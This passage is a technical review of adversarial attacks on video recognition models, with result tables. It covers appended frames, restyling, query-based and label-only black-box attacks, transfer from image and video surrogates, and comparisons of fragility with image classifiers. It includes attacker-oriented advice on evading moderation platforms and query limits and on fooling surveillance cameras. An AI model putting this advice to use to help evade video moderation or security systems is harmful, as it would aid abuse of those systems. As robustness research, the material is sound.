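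Some attacks make obvious changes and rely on viewers finding them normal. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added a "thanks for watching" screen to the end of a video and faintly perturbed only those frames. In their example, the classifier still labeled the video "bench press" when the added screen was plain, but labeled it "surfing" when the screen was perturbed.

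When each video had its own perturbation, two altered frames out of 28 fooled six models on 95% to 100% of UCF101 videos. The perturbation on each altered frame was smaller than in a comparison attack on the original frames. Chen and colleagues suggest that the shared ending makes videos look more alike to the model and so brings them closer to the boundary between classes.

A universal version of the attack was less consistent. On UCF101, its success ranged from 47% to 98% depending on the model, and on HMDB51 it fooled one version of I3D on only 2.3% of videos. An attacker can add an ending to an uploaded video but not to a live feed, which has no end, and the attack would not affect a model that never samples the last frames.

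Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *StyleFool*, changed the colours and textures of the whole video. Their method works in three steps:

1. It picks a "style image" whose main colours are close to those of the video's first frame.
2. It redraws every frame in the style of that image while keeping the content recognisable.
3. If the model still gives the right label, it adds a small perturbation, which it improves by repeatedly querying the model.

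Redrawing each frame separately could make colours and textures jump from one frame to the next. To limit this, the second step shifts the previous frame along the scene's estimated motion and penalises differences between the shifted frame and the current one. This penalty has a similar purpose to Pony and colleagues' roughness penalty. On UCF101, more than half of the restyled videos fooled C3D before the third step.

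The restyled videos differ visibly from the originals, so many of them would not count as adversarial examples under the usual definition. Cao and colleagues instead asked 160 people whether the videos looked natural. Participants rated 51% of the altered videos and 57% of the originals as natural. The difference was not statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.07 was close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that a larger survey might confirm it. The test is also less informative because even the originals scored low.

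### What viewers notice

Participants in the *Just One Moment* viewing test easily noticed flicker, though Pony and colleagues presented it as something viewers might mistake for a change in lighting. *Just One Moment* cites earlier research on video quality which found that people notice distortions that change over time more easily than distortions within a frame.

The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether people will see it. Pony and colleagues judged from their juggling video that a slow change in colour may be less visible than a smaller, faster one. Strong noise may also go unnoticed if it lasts only one frame. The viewing test did not include a fixed pattern as strong as the flicker, so it does not show which of the two an attacker should prefer.

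Pony and colleagues acknowledge that their universal flicker is visible. They suggest using it where nobody watches the video, or where a viewer would see the flicker but not suspect an attack. In a shop or a car park, a viewer could plausibly blame a faulty lamp, but that explanation would be less convincing if the flicker appeared only during thefts.

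## How are video models attacked without access to their weights?

An attacker who lacks a model's weights cannot use backpropagation to compute its gradient. The attacker can instead query the model many times and estimate the gradient from changes in its output, or make the perturbation on a different model and rely on it transferring to the target.

Querying looks hopeless for video, because the gradient has millions of entries. But a large input also allows a large total perturbation, which makes up for much of the error in a poor estimate. (Budgets in this section are steps on the 0–255 scale unless stated otherwise.)

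### Estimating a gradient from outputs

The simplest method, finite differences, estimates one entry of the gradient at a time. The attacker queries the model with one input value raised by a small amount h, and again with it lowered by h from the original, then divides the difference between the two losses by 2h. This takes two queries per value, or 301,056 for a 224 × 224 colour frame and 9.6 million for a 32-frame clip. An iterative attack such as PGD has to repeat these queries at every step because it needs a new gradient each time.

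An evolution strategy changes all the values at once. The attacker draws n random directions u₁ to uₙ, each the same shape as the video, and queries the model a small distance σ either side of the video along each one. The estimate is

ĝ = (1/n) · Σ uₖ · [L(x + σuₖ) − L(x − σuₖ)] / 2σ

Each direction counts in proportion to how much it raises the loss, so the average leans towards the true gradient.

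The earlier four-value digit classifier has weights (0.05, −0.03, 0.04, −0.02), but the attacker can now read only the score s. Finite differences recover all four weights with eight queries. An attacker using an evolution strategy might instead draw the directions (1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, −1) and learn from four queries that s rises by 0.08 and 0.06 per unit step along them. Multiplying each direction by its increase and averaging the results gives (0.07, 0.01, 0.01, −0.07), which has the right sign for three of the four values. Moving every value by 8 against those signs lowers s from 0.6 to −0.04, which turns the "7" into a "3".

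The cosine similarity between a gradient estimated from n random directions and the true gradient is about √(n/d), where d is the number of input values. An input with 32 times as many values therefore needs 32 times as many queries for an equally accurate estimate. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured this similarity in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* for a plain evolution strategy that used 96 queries, or 48 directions, per estimate. For 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, they measured 0.0030, close to the 0.0032 given by the formula, which means the estimate was almost perpendicular to the true gradient.

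The gradient estimate can still be good enough. A perturbation that changes every value by ε has an L2 norm of ε√d, so its component along the gradient has a length of about ε√d × √(n/d) = ε√n, which doesn't depend on the input size. Jiang and colleagues allowed a budget of 0.05 on a 0–1 scale, or about 13 steps on a 0–255 scale, so a single estimate with n = 48 gives a component of 0.05 × √48 ≈ 0.35. In the image-resolution experiments described earlier, perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.41 to 0.91 were enough to fool an undefended ResNet50 on most food photographs.

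A rough calculation, which treats the model as linear, suggests that extra frames protect a model against attackers who rely on queries but not against those who have its weights. If the model averages its frames' scores, the L2 norm of its gradient falls as 1/√T for T frames, so an attacker who relies on queries needs about T times as many for the same effect. An attacker with the weights can get the same effect with the same per-value budget, however many frames there are.

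### Borrowing patterns from image models

Jiang and colleagues expected attacks on videos to need about 100 times as many queries as attacks on images, which had used roughly 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on ImageNet. Their own attack, V-BAD, was meant to avoid that cost. It needs only the model's top label and the probability of that label, and repeats four steps:

1. It runs each frame through public image models and computes which way to move each value to distort the models' internal features.
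2. It divides each frame into an 8 × 8 grid and treats the pattern in each cell as a single direction. A 32-frame clip then has 2,048 directions to weigh instead of 4.8 million values.
3. It uses an evolution strategy, with 48 queries, to estimate how strongly to apply each cell's pattern and with which sign.
4. It takes one PGD step along the corrected pattern.

A targeted attack is harder because the attacker sees the probability of the target class only when that class is the model's top prediction. V-BAD therefore starts from a video of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original video, rejecting any step that changes the top prediction.

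The table compares V-BAD with a plain evolution strategy that estimates every value separately. It gives the average number of queries per successful attack, with the success rate in brackets. The attacker could make up to 300,000 queries per video.

| Model | Dataset | Untargeted, plain | Untargeted, V-BAD | Targeted, plain | Targeted, V-BAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | UCF101 | 11,571 (98%) | 3,642 (100%) | 104,986 (96%) | 60,687 (98%) |
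| I3D | HMDB51 | 4,162 (100%) | 1,152 (100%) | 62,744 (97%) | 34,260 (97%) |
| I3D | Kinetics-400 | 3,167 (100%) | 1,012 (100%) | 84,380 (97%) | 54,528 (100%) |
| Image network with LSTM | UCF101 | 12,628 (100%) | 784 (100%) | 159,723 (60%) | 84,294 (93%) |
| Image network with LSTM | HMDB51 | 1,013 (100%) | 197 (100%) | 72,697 (90%) | 44,944 (98%) |
| Image network with LSTM | Kinetics-400 | 1,480 (100%) | 293 (100%) | 117,368 (85%) | 70,897 (97%) |

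Even the plain method always needed far fewer than 100 times as many queries as an image attack. V-BAD cut the queries needed for untargeted attacks by a factor of three or four on I3D and 5 to 16 on the recurrent model. The recurrent model runs an ImageNet-trained network on each frame, so it has more in common than I3D does with the image models that supply the patterns.

In a smaller test on 20 classes of UCF101, V-BAD averaged 107,499 queries with random patterns, 57,361 with one image model, and 49,797 with three. Replacing the evolution strategy with finite differences, at a similar number of queries per step, cut the success rate from 100% to 70%.

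Before correction, the image models' patterns as a whole were no better aligned with the video model's gradient than a random direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.0003. After correction, the similarity was 0.0047, about twice what the formula predicts for 48 queries with random patterns. This is probably because the pattern within a cell often follows the gradient or runs directly against it, and the attacker can use the queries to tell which.

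### Searching fewer frames and regions

Later attacks use fewer queries by searching only part of the video. *Heuristic Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2020) starts with the direction from the original video to a video of another class. The attack measures how far the original must move in that direction before its label changes. At each step, it tries 20 small random changes to the direction and uses the results to adjust the direction so that this distance gets shorter.

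One attack finds key frames by removing the perturbation from one frame at a time. If the model still assigns high confidence to the wrong label, the attack can leave that frame unperturbed. It also restricts the perturbation to salient regions, mostly the foreground. For a C3D model on UCF101, choosing frames reduced the median number of queries from 17,998 to 16,292, and choosing regions as well reduced it to 12,940. For a recurrent model on the same dataset, choosing frames alone raised the median from 12,360 to 14,714. The search for key frames accounts for about 12% of all queries in untargeted attacks.

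GEO-TRAP (2021) uses geometric transformations, such as shifts and changes of scale, to describe how the search directions change from frame to frame, so the attacker does not have to search each frame independently.

*Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Wei, Wang and Yan, 2023) presents AstFocus, an attack that chooses frames and regions together. It trains two small networks by reinforcement learning while the attack runs. One network selects up to ten key frames, and the other selects a region of 65 × 65 pixels in each frame. Both receive a reward when the perturbation lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. An evolution strategy estimates the gradient only for the chosen parts.

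They also reran rival attacks on 100 videos from UCF101 and 50 from HMDB51, with a limit of 15,000 queries per video. The table gives the average number of queries, including those spent on failed attacks, with the success rate in brackets. TSM is an image network that exchanges some features between neighbouring frames. The last column comes from *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025), which used a limit of 10,000.

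| Model | Dataset | V-BAD | Heuristic search | GEO-TRAP | AstFocus | 2025 attack, noise version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | UCF101 | 2,803 (84%) | 10,657 (40%) | 3,782 (88%) | 1,138 (96%) | 865 (84%) |
| TSN | UCF101 | 2,450 (84%) | 9,135 (51%) | 3,782 (75%) | 2,015 (99%) | 886 (94%) |
| C3D | UCF101 | 4,890 (75%) | 14,160 (30%) | 7,045 (75%) | 4,224 (90%) | 2,829 (96%) |
| SlowFast | UCF101 | 4,089 (77%) | 12,776 (34%) | 4,334 (84%) | 1,435 (93%) | 852 (86%) |
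| TSM | HMDB51 | 1,818 (92%) | 10,385 (58%) | 3,164 (92%) | 1,529 (100%) | 802 (88%) |
| TSN | HMDB51 | 2,373 (90%) | 10,146 (58%) | 3,392 (88%) | 2,198 (96%) | 948 (94%) |
| C3D | HMDB51 | 4,107 (78%) | 10,534 (42%) | 5,082 (84%) | 3,628 (92%) | 320 (100%) |
| SlowFast | HMDB51 | 5,442 (72%) | 9,094 (54%) | 5,741 (78%) | 2,295 (96%) | 359 (97%) |

On Kinetics-400, AstFocus averaged between 851 and 2,416 queries and succeeded on 96% to 100% of videos. Targeted attacks still needed many more queries. With a limit of 30,000, AstFocus averaged 7,319 to 13,970 across the three datasets and succeeded on 74% to 100% of videos, while V-BAD succeeded on 34% to 64%.

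The heuristic search does much worse here than in its own paper, where every attack succeeded. That earlier success rate is not very informative, because the search starts from a video that the model already labels differently and then shrinks the change, with no fixed budget to meet.

Much of AstFocus's reduction in queries comes from searching a smaller part of the video, even a randomly chosen one. On 20 videos from HMDB51, an attack on the whole video fooled C3D 73% of the time with an average of 3,662 queries. Attacking random frames and regions raised success to 87% and cut the average to 2,632. Using the trained networks to choose them raised success to 100% and cut the average to 2,227. The linear calculation above does not predict any benefit from a random choice, so it must leave out something about how these attacks build up over many steps.

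The 2025 figures look better than they are. Ramesh Babu and colleagues took most of the rival results from the AstFocus tests, which had a higher query limit than their own. A lower limit reduces the average query count whenever an attack fails. They also trained their networks beforehand on feedback from the target model, and do not report how many queries that took. Those extra queries matter less to someone altering thousands of videos than to someone altering one. Their reported perturbation sizes for C3D on HMDB51 also match those for TSM to three decimal places in all three versions of the attack, which suggests a copying error.

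### When the model returns only a label

Most of these attacks rely on small changes in the probability the model returns. If a service returns only a label, most small changes to a video leave the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing from them.

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring the size of the change. The attack pastes rectangles from a video of the target class onto some frames of the original. It keeps a set of candidates that all produce the target label, each with its own altered frames and rectangle corners. To make a new candidate, it shifts the corners of the best one by a fraction of the difference between two others. The new candidate can alter a frame only if the best one already did, which pushes the search towards fewer frames. The attack discards any candidate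 that loses the target label and favours those that cover less area.

The attack now uses the label only to check whether the model is still fooled, while the search reduces the patch area, which varies smoothly. The paper reports a 100% fooling rate on models trained on UCF101 and Kinetics-400. As with the heuristic search, a perfect rate is almost guaranteed because the attack starts with large patches that already fool the model, so the size of the final patches is the better measure. The patches are also visible, so many of these videos would not count as adversarial examples under the usual definition. V-DSA, the attack described earlier that links altered pixels by optical flow, also needs only labels, but it changes scattered pixels instead of patches.

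### Transfer from another video model

A transfer attack needs no queries at all. Researchers call the model on which the attacker computes the perturbation the surrogate.

Plain attacks transfer poorly between video models. In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) attribute this partly to models relying on different frames. They blanked out one frame at a time in 400 Kinetics clips to measure how much each frame mattered to six models, and found that the frame rankings had little in common across models. Two other measures of importance gave the same result. A perturbation that exploits the frames one model depends on may therefore miss the frames that matter to another.

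Their remedy is to make the perturbation depend less on exact timing. At each step, the attacker circularly shifts the clip by every whole number of frames from −7 to +7. The attacker then computes the gradient for each of the 15 versions, shifts the gradients back into alignment and averages them, giving more weight to small shifts. This requires 15 times as much computation per step but no extra knowledge of the target.

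With a budget of 16, the method fooled unseen models on an average of 61.6% of Kinetics-400 videos and 48.6% of UCF101 videos. It helped much less when the surrogate was TPN, a network that combines features from several depths to handle fast and slow actions. Larger shifts did worse, probably because they change the gradient too much.

One-step attacks also transferred better than ten-step attacks, the reverse of what researchers usually find for images. Extra steps seem to fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate's own timing. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, largely removed this disadvantage on Kinetics-400. With both momentum and time shifts, the ten-step attack succeeded on 63.5% of videos.

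### Transfer from image models

An image model can also serve as the surrogate. *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) attacks each frame separately, using networks trained only on ImageNet photographs. These networks have no label for an action such as "abseiling", so the attack cannot raise the loss on the correct label. Instead, it changes each frame to make the network's middle-layer features as dissimilar as possible from those of the original frame. It then puts the altered frames back in order.

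Both transfer studies used the same six video models and a perturbation budget of 16. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the target models. Dispersion reduction is an older image attack that reduces the variation in a network's features.

| Attack | Surrogate | Kinetics-400 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal translation | One video model | 61.6% | 48.6% |
| Dispersion reduction | One image model (ResNet-101) | 41.4% | 20.3% |
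| Image-to-video | One image model (ResNet-101) | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| Image-to-video | Four image models | 77.9% | 65.7% |

Attacks made on image models can transfer to video models because the early layers of both detect similar things, such as edges and textures. In 400 Kinetics videos, the image models' features resembled those from the first block of the video models, for both clean and attacked frames. Attacks on the image models' middle layers transferred best. The researchers trained the video models from scratch on Kinetics-400, so the similarity did not come from shared weights. The two kinds of model do share a design, though, since all six video models are built on 3D versions of ResNet. ResNet-101 was also the most effective single image surrogate.

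The image-to-video attack transfers strongly even though V-BAD's image patterns had almost no overall similarity to the video model's gradient. Similarity to the gradient at one point doesn't reliably predict the effect of 60 updates. V-BAD took one gradient sign per step, aimed at randomly chosen features, while the image-to-video attack makes 60 updates that all push away from the original features.

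An image network processes one frame at a time and cannot represent motion. It can still guide a successful attack on most videos, so corrupting appearance is usually enough. This agrees with the earlier finding that several models still label most frozen videos correctly. It does not prove that these models ignore motion, because the attack computes each frame's perturbation separately, and the noise may vary from frame to frame and also disturb the motion features.

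Motion also appears to matter. On Kinetics-400, perturbations made on TPN-101 transferred to other designs better than those made on image models. The researchers suggest that TPN captures movement well and that Kinetics contains more movement than UCF101, so disrupting it helps an attack more on Kinetics. A direct test would compare video and image surrogates on actions that differ only in motion, such as opening and closing a door.

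### One pattern for unseen models

U3D, the procedural noise designed by Xie and colleagues, combines transfer with a universal pattern. They search for noise settings that move a surrogate's internal features as far as possible from those of the clean videos, reasoning that features transfer between models better than final scores do. They search using particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate settings move towards the best ones found so far.

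The attack used C3D as its surrogate, so the success rate of at least 80% on I3D, reported earlier, shows that it transfers to an unseen model. Noise with random settings was about half as successful, so part of this transfer doesn't depend on a surrogate. An attacker who has the settings can generate the noise in about 0.015 seconds per frame, fast enough to alter a live feed at most common frame rates. Querying the target model raised the success rate only slightly.

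### When a service limits queries

At 1,000 queries a day, V-BAD's average targeted attack on I3D with UCF101 would take two months, while an average untargeted AstFocus attack on TSM would take little more than a day. So a limit in the thousands does not protect a model from someone determined to get one particular video mislabelled, especially if they can open several accounts. A limit of a few dozen queries would be far below the average number of queries used by every query attack in the tables above.

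Transfer attacks are the more realistic threat when queries are limited or the service hides its probabilities. A person who uploads a video to a moderated platform may learn only whether it stays up. They can prepare the video on public image models, check it against several public video models and upload it once. They could also use any remaining queries to test versions made with different surrogate models. An attacker targeting a live camera cannot submit the same scene repeatedly, so the practical choice is to prepare a pattern in advance.

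These transfer results are all for untargeted attacks. An attacker who needs a specific wrong label still has to make thousands of queries, so strict query limits protect better against someone passing a video off as a chosen action than against someone hiding the action it shows.

The success rates may also be lower against a commercial service. In the temporal-translation study, the surrogates and targets were trained on the same public datasets, and no model in the tables is a video transformer. A company's model may have different training data and classes, and its software may compress or resample the uploaded video before classifying it. Similar differences affect transfer to models that answer questions about videos, which a later section covers.

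## Are video classifiers more fragile than image classifiers?

No published experiment has settled this question. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending video models, gives the usual argument for greater fragility: videos have more dimensions than images, so they expose "a larger attack surface" and are easier to attack. The paper cites no evidence for this. Video does give attackers more options, such as choosing which frame to alter or making the picture flicker, but that does not mean a smaller change is enough to fool a classifier.

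The few indirect comparisons point in different directions, and most of them change several things besides the number of frames. (Budgets in this section are steps on the 0–255 scale.)

### The same attack on images and videos

*Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając et al., 2018) tested one attack on both kinds of model, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF101. The attack added a thin coloured border around the picture and left the picture itself unchanged. The border's colours could take any value, and the same border went around every image or video. The paper compared the models' accuracy with the optimised border to their accuracy with a border of random colours.

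| Border width | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, optimised | UCF101, random | UCF101, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No border | 76.13% | 76.13% | 85.95% | 85.95% |
| 1 pixel | 70.13% | 10.53% | 82.57% | 65.77% |
| 2 pixels | 67.63% | 0.44% | 80.53% | 22.12% |
| 3 pixels | 68.36% | 0.11% | 81.11% | 9.45% |
| 4 pixels | 67.25% | 0.10% | 79.74% | 2.05% |

With a border one pixel wide, the video model was far more robust than the image model. At four pixels, both models failed almost completely. The ImageNet border usually made the classifier predict "maypole". A classifier that predicts the same class for every image is still right 0.1% of the time, because it gets one of the 1,000 classes right.

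The video frames were 112 pixels wide and the images 224, so a one-pixel border made up 3.5% of the video frame but only 1.8% of the image. The gap is larger when the borders cover the same share of the picture. A two-pixel border on the image, which also covers 3.5%, reduced accuracy to 0.44%, compared with 65.77% for the one-pixel border on the video.

Other differences favoured the attack on images:

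- ImageNet has 1,000 classes and UCF101 has 101, so an image usually has more similar classes that it could be mistaken for.
- The one-pixel border gave the attacker 2,700 values to choose for the images but only 1,356 for the videos, because all 16 frames of a clip had the same border. A border that changed from frame to frame would have had 21,696.
- The attackers optimised the image border over five passes through more than a million images. Sixty passes through UCF101, at one clip per video, would be at most 800,000 clips.

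Repeating the border probably weakened the attack, but perhaps not by much, since fixed patterns were at most moderately less effective than changing ones in the C3D experiments described earlier.

The two networks also have different designs, and these results don't show how much each difference contributed. In this study, a video model resisted an attack better than an image model did, so video models aren't always more fragile. The study doesn't show which kind is more fragile in general.

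### Why common budgets cannot rank the models

Most attack papers use budgets so large that undefended image and video models fail almost every time. On a 224 × 224 image, a budget of 8 allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of 12.2, at least 13 times what was needed to fool an undefended ResNet50 on most food photographs in the resolution experiments described earlier. With the same budget, a repeated-step version of the fast gradient sign method fooled the undefended video models in VCR-Bench, the benchmark from Plinskiy and colleagues, 93.0% of the time on average.

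When attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time on both models, a ceiling effect hides which model is weaker, because its success rate has almost no room to rise. Suppose the smallest budgets that fool an image model on five test images are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0, and those that fool a video model on five clips are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. At a budget of 8, both models fail on all five inputs. At 0.5, the image model fails on two and the video model on four. At 0.05, neither model fails on any. The full difference appears only in the smallest budgets themselves, which have a median of 0.8 for the image model and 0.3 for the video model.

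According to *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023), this smallest perturbation takes the input exactly to the boundary between two classes, meets that boundary at a right angle, and has an L2 norm equal to the input's distance from the boundary. This suggests a way to check whether an attack has found the minimum. Shrinking the perturbation even slightly should restore the right answer. If the perturbation still works at 80% of its size, the attack overestimated the model's robustness.

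### Three-dimensional medical scans

The best evidence for greater fragility comes from medicine. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) compares classifiers of flat medical images with a classifier of brain CT scans, which are stacks of 30 slices. It used attack budgets between 0.01 and 0.2, which avoided a ceiling effect. The attack succeeded more often on the scans than on the flat images, and the difference was especially large at 0.02.

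The study attributes this to the number of input values, which it gives as 30 × 270 × 270 for a scan (about 2.2 million) and 256 × 256 × 3 for an image (about 197,000). But the scan classifier was trained on crops of 30 × 128 × 128. If the attack also used crops, the scans had only 2.5 times as many values as the images, not 11 times. The networks and tasks also differed. The scan classifier was a 3D ResNet-18 that distinguished four causes of brain haemorrhage, while the image classifiers used a ResNet-50 and only detected whether a disease was present.

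Vulnerability can differ greatly between tasks even without a third dimension. In the same study, attacks on chest X-rays needed a budget of about 0.5 to succeed 95% of the time, while attacks on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 needed about 8. The X-rays had 64 times as many values, which would explain an eightfold difference under the square-root rule, but the actual difference was 16-fold.

A second experiment in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* is more informative because it kept the task the same. Halving the scans along all three axes left an eighth of the values and made the classifier much more robust. This supports a link between input size and fragility. However, shrinking a scan also removes fine detail, and the experiment did not vary the number of slices and their resolution separately. Brain slices also differ from video frames, which show the same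 scene at different times.

### Adding frames to the same task

A better comparison keeps the task fixed and changes only the number of frames. Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, using a system that finds cars in footage from a moving vehicle. They measured average precision, which rewards finding every car and penalises false detections. Without an attack, the detector scored 73.20% with four frames, 63.12% with three and 52.18% with two. They concluded that using more frames improves both robustness and accuracy.

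The published results do not support the conclusion about robustness. They include no scores under attack for the two-frame and three-frame detectors. The paper also says that the attack became weaker as the number of frames fell, which seems to be evidence against the conclusion. The four-frame detector was hardly robust, since a universal perturbation cut its score to 9.03% at a budget of 5 and 0.15% at a budget of 10.

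Pavlitskaya and colleagues also attacked different parts of a four-frame input, using a second driving dataset and a budget of 10. Perturbing only the oldest frame reduced the score from 74.82% to 58.46%, while perturbing all four reduced it to 2.08%. The clean frames therefore gave some protection, but an attacker who controls the whole video can perturb them too.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) made a more complete comparison in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. They trained models on UCF101 with two to five frames and attacked only one frame. One design joined the frames into a single input for a convolutional network, while the other ran a network on each frame and averaged the outputs.

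| Frames | Joined at the input, clean | Joined at the input, attacked | Averaged at the output, clean | Averaged at the output, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.7% | 16.3% | 72.4% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 20.8% | 73.0% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 68.3% | 20.0% | 74.0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 22.5% | 73.5% | 67.0% |

With five frames, the averaging model kept 91% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the other model kept 32%. Both had similar accuracy without an attack, so the way a model combines frames can matter far more than how many it takes in. Yang and colleagues suggest that when a network mixes frames early, the altered frame affects how it processes the clean ones, whereas processing frames separately prevents this until the model combines the results at the end.

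Averaging does not protect a model at every stage, though. In another of their experiments, a model averaged internal features from images, motion and sound to recognise kitchen activities. Its accuracy fell from 27.6% to 0.0% when the attacker altered any one of the three. This is probably because internal features can grow very large, so one altered source can outweigh two clean ones. When a model averages probabilities instead, each frame has limited influence because a probability cannot exceed one.

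The UCF101 experiment provides little evidence about attacks on whole videos. An attacker limited to one frame controls half of a two-frame clip but only a fifth of a five-frame clip, so longer clips should be somewhat harder to attack. If the attacker could alter every frame, extra frames might not make the averaging model any more robust, as in the earlier digit example.

Memory of past frames can also help either the attacker or the defender. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) measured the error an attack caused in a driving model's internal map of its surroundings, compared with the map the model would have built without an attack. Altering only the current frame gave an error of 0.16. When every frame was altered, the error rose from 0.11 on the first frame to 0.27 on the second, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28. Errors carried over from earlier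 frames therefore made the attack stronger but did not keep building up.

### Differences among video models

Plinskiy and colleagues designed VCR-Bench to compare video models with one another under a common procedure. The software loads a video, samples clips repeatably, prepares them as each model requires, runs an attack and combines the clip scores into a label. It also records the perturbation's size and visibility, running time and memory use.

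The software supports 30 models, and the paper gives results for 19. The main tests used 100 randomly selected videos from Kinetics-400. All attacks were targeted. White-box attacks had a budget of 8 and up to 20 steps, and black-box attacks had up to 200 steps. The table gives averages over the attacks, sorted from lowest to highest success rate.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy | Average steps |
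|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% | 18.86 |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% | 14.72 |
| TSN | 67.84% | 58.41% | 28.21% | 16.22 |
| TPN | 63.12% | 59.63% | 25.48% | 13.38 |
| ONE-PEACE | 71.09% | 60.66% | 27.96% | 14.64 |
| Video Swin | 74.77% | 62.03% | 28.39% | 13.52 |
| TSM with non-local layers | 62.64% | 64.22% | 22.41% | 14.38 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% | 12.69 |
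| TimeSformer | 75.18% | 66.06% | 25.52% | 13.30 |
| ILA | 79.64% | 66.17% | 26.95% | 16.24 |
| TANet | 60.55% | 67.03% | 19.96% | 15.21 |
| MViTv2 | 75.66% | 67.57% | 24.54% | 11.98 |
| UniFormer | 76.51% | 68.37% | 24.20% | 13.47 |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% | 12.53 |
| VideoMAE | 76.70% | 69.06% | 23.73% | 11.37 |
| C2D | 66.93% | 69.21% | 20.61% | 12.86 |
| ActionCLIP | 66.91% | 72.38% | 18.48% | 20.00 |
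| AMD | 77.75% | 72.55% | 21.34% | 10.96 |
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% | 15.66 |

Plinskiy and colleagues infer that robustness depends less on a model's size, clean accuracy or general type than on how it combines evidence over time. They cite TAdaFormer, which adapts some of its weights to each frame, and the low attack success rates against older models such as TSM, TSN and TPN.

The claim that clean accuracy explains little is correct. Across the 19 models, the correlation between clean accuracy and attack success rate is only about −0.15. But the published table does not list model sizes, so readers cannot check the claim about size.

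The evidence about combining frames is mixed. TSM resisted attacks better than a version with non-local layers, which let every part of the clip influence every other part. Their success rates were 54.9% and 64.2%, and the two models are otherwise similar, so this pair supports the inference. Two other comparisons do not:

- TANet also adapts its processing over time to each video, yet attacks succeeded 67.0% of the time, compared with 49.5% for TAdaFormer.
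- C2D and TSN both run an image network on the frames and pool the results, yet their success rates were 69.2% and 58.4%.

The older models' advantage also depends on the measure. In robust accuracy, VideoMAEv2, TSM, Video Swin, TSN and ONE-PEACE differ by at most 0.7 percentage points. Only TAdaFormer is clearly ahead on both measures.

The averages also combine attacks with very different success rates. Plinskiy and colleagues report success rates for seven attacks on undefended models, each averaged over the models. Five attacks succeeded between 87.5% and 93.0% of the time, close to the 100% limit, while the other two succeeded only 9.6% and 12.6% of the time. A model's average can therefore change because of attacks that rarely succeed.

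The two weak attacks can't fully explain TAdaFormer's lead. Even if they never fooled it, the five strong attacks would have succeeded against it about 69% of the time, assuming all seven counted equally, compared with 90% on average across the models. The strong attacks might still have needed more steps. Attacks on TAdaFormer used an average of 18.86 steps, close to the limit of 20, and Plinskiy and colleagues warn that a model may appear robust only because the attack stopped too early. Running the same attacks for 200 steps would show whether the lead is real.

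Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. With 80 correctly classified videos, a success rate of 50% for a single attack has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Averaging over attacks reduces this only partly, because every attack uses the same videos. Also, if every run had used the same 100 videos and settings, the clean accuracies would be whole percentages. They are not, so some runs must have differed.

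How a model combines frames probably affects its robustness. Two findings are consistent with this: Musso (2026) reports that detectors of fake videos became more robust when they combined evidence over more of a video, and *Just One Moment* found that I3D weights frames unevenly. But the VCR-Bench results do not show that how a model combines frames matters most. They also cannot show whether video models are more fragile than image models, because the benchmark includes no image classification task.

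### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would start from one network design and one set of labelled videos. Researchers would train versions that take 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 frames, with the one-frame version serving as the image classifier. They would train each version several times with different random starting weights and attack only videos that every version classifies correctly. They would repeat this for a model that averages its frames' scores and for one that mixes frames early.

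For each video, they would run several attacks and keep the smallest perturbation that changes the label, once under the L∞ norm and once under the L2 norm. The search would have to be equally thorough at every clip length. Ramesh Babu and colleagues note that the time axis makes testing much more computationally demanding, and a tester who compensated by taking fewer steps on long clips would make those clips look more robust than they are.

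Suppose the one-frame version fails when every value in a 224 × 224 frame changes by 0.33 steps, which is an L2 norm of 0.5 when colours are on a 0–1 scale. The table gives three possible results for 16 frames, assuming for simplicity that every value changes by the same amount.

| Smallest change per value | Smallest total L2 norm | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2.0 | Equally fragile per value, more robust in total |
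| 0.08 | 0.5 | Four times as fragile per value, equally fragile in total |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | More fragile by both measures |

*VideoPure* does not specify which measure its claim refers to. The first two results would support different answers depending on the measure, but the third would support the claim under both.

Comparing real clips with clips made by repeating one frame 16 times would help explain the result. Repeating a frame increases the number of values without adding new content, so the comparison would separate the effects of size and content. Including a dataset in which the label depends on motion would also help, because a model can often recognise a UCF101 action from a single frame. The VCR-Bench software already supports one such dataset, Something-Something v2.

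Image researchers already have a template for the procedure in *RobustBench*. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed the budgets, ran the same white-box and black-box attacks on every classifier, and invited outsiders to submit stronger attacks designed for particular defences. Their public ranking covers more than 120 models.
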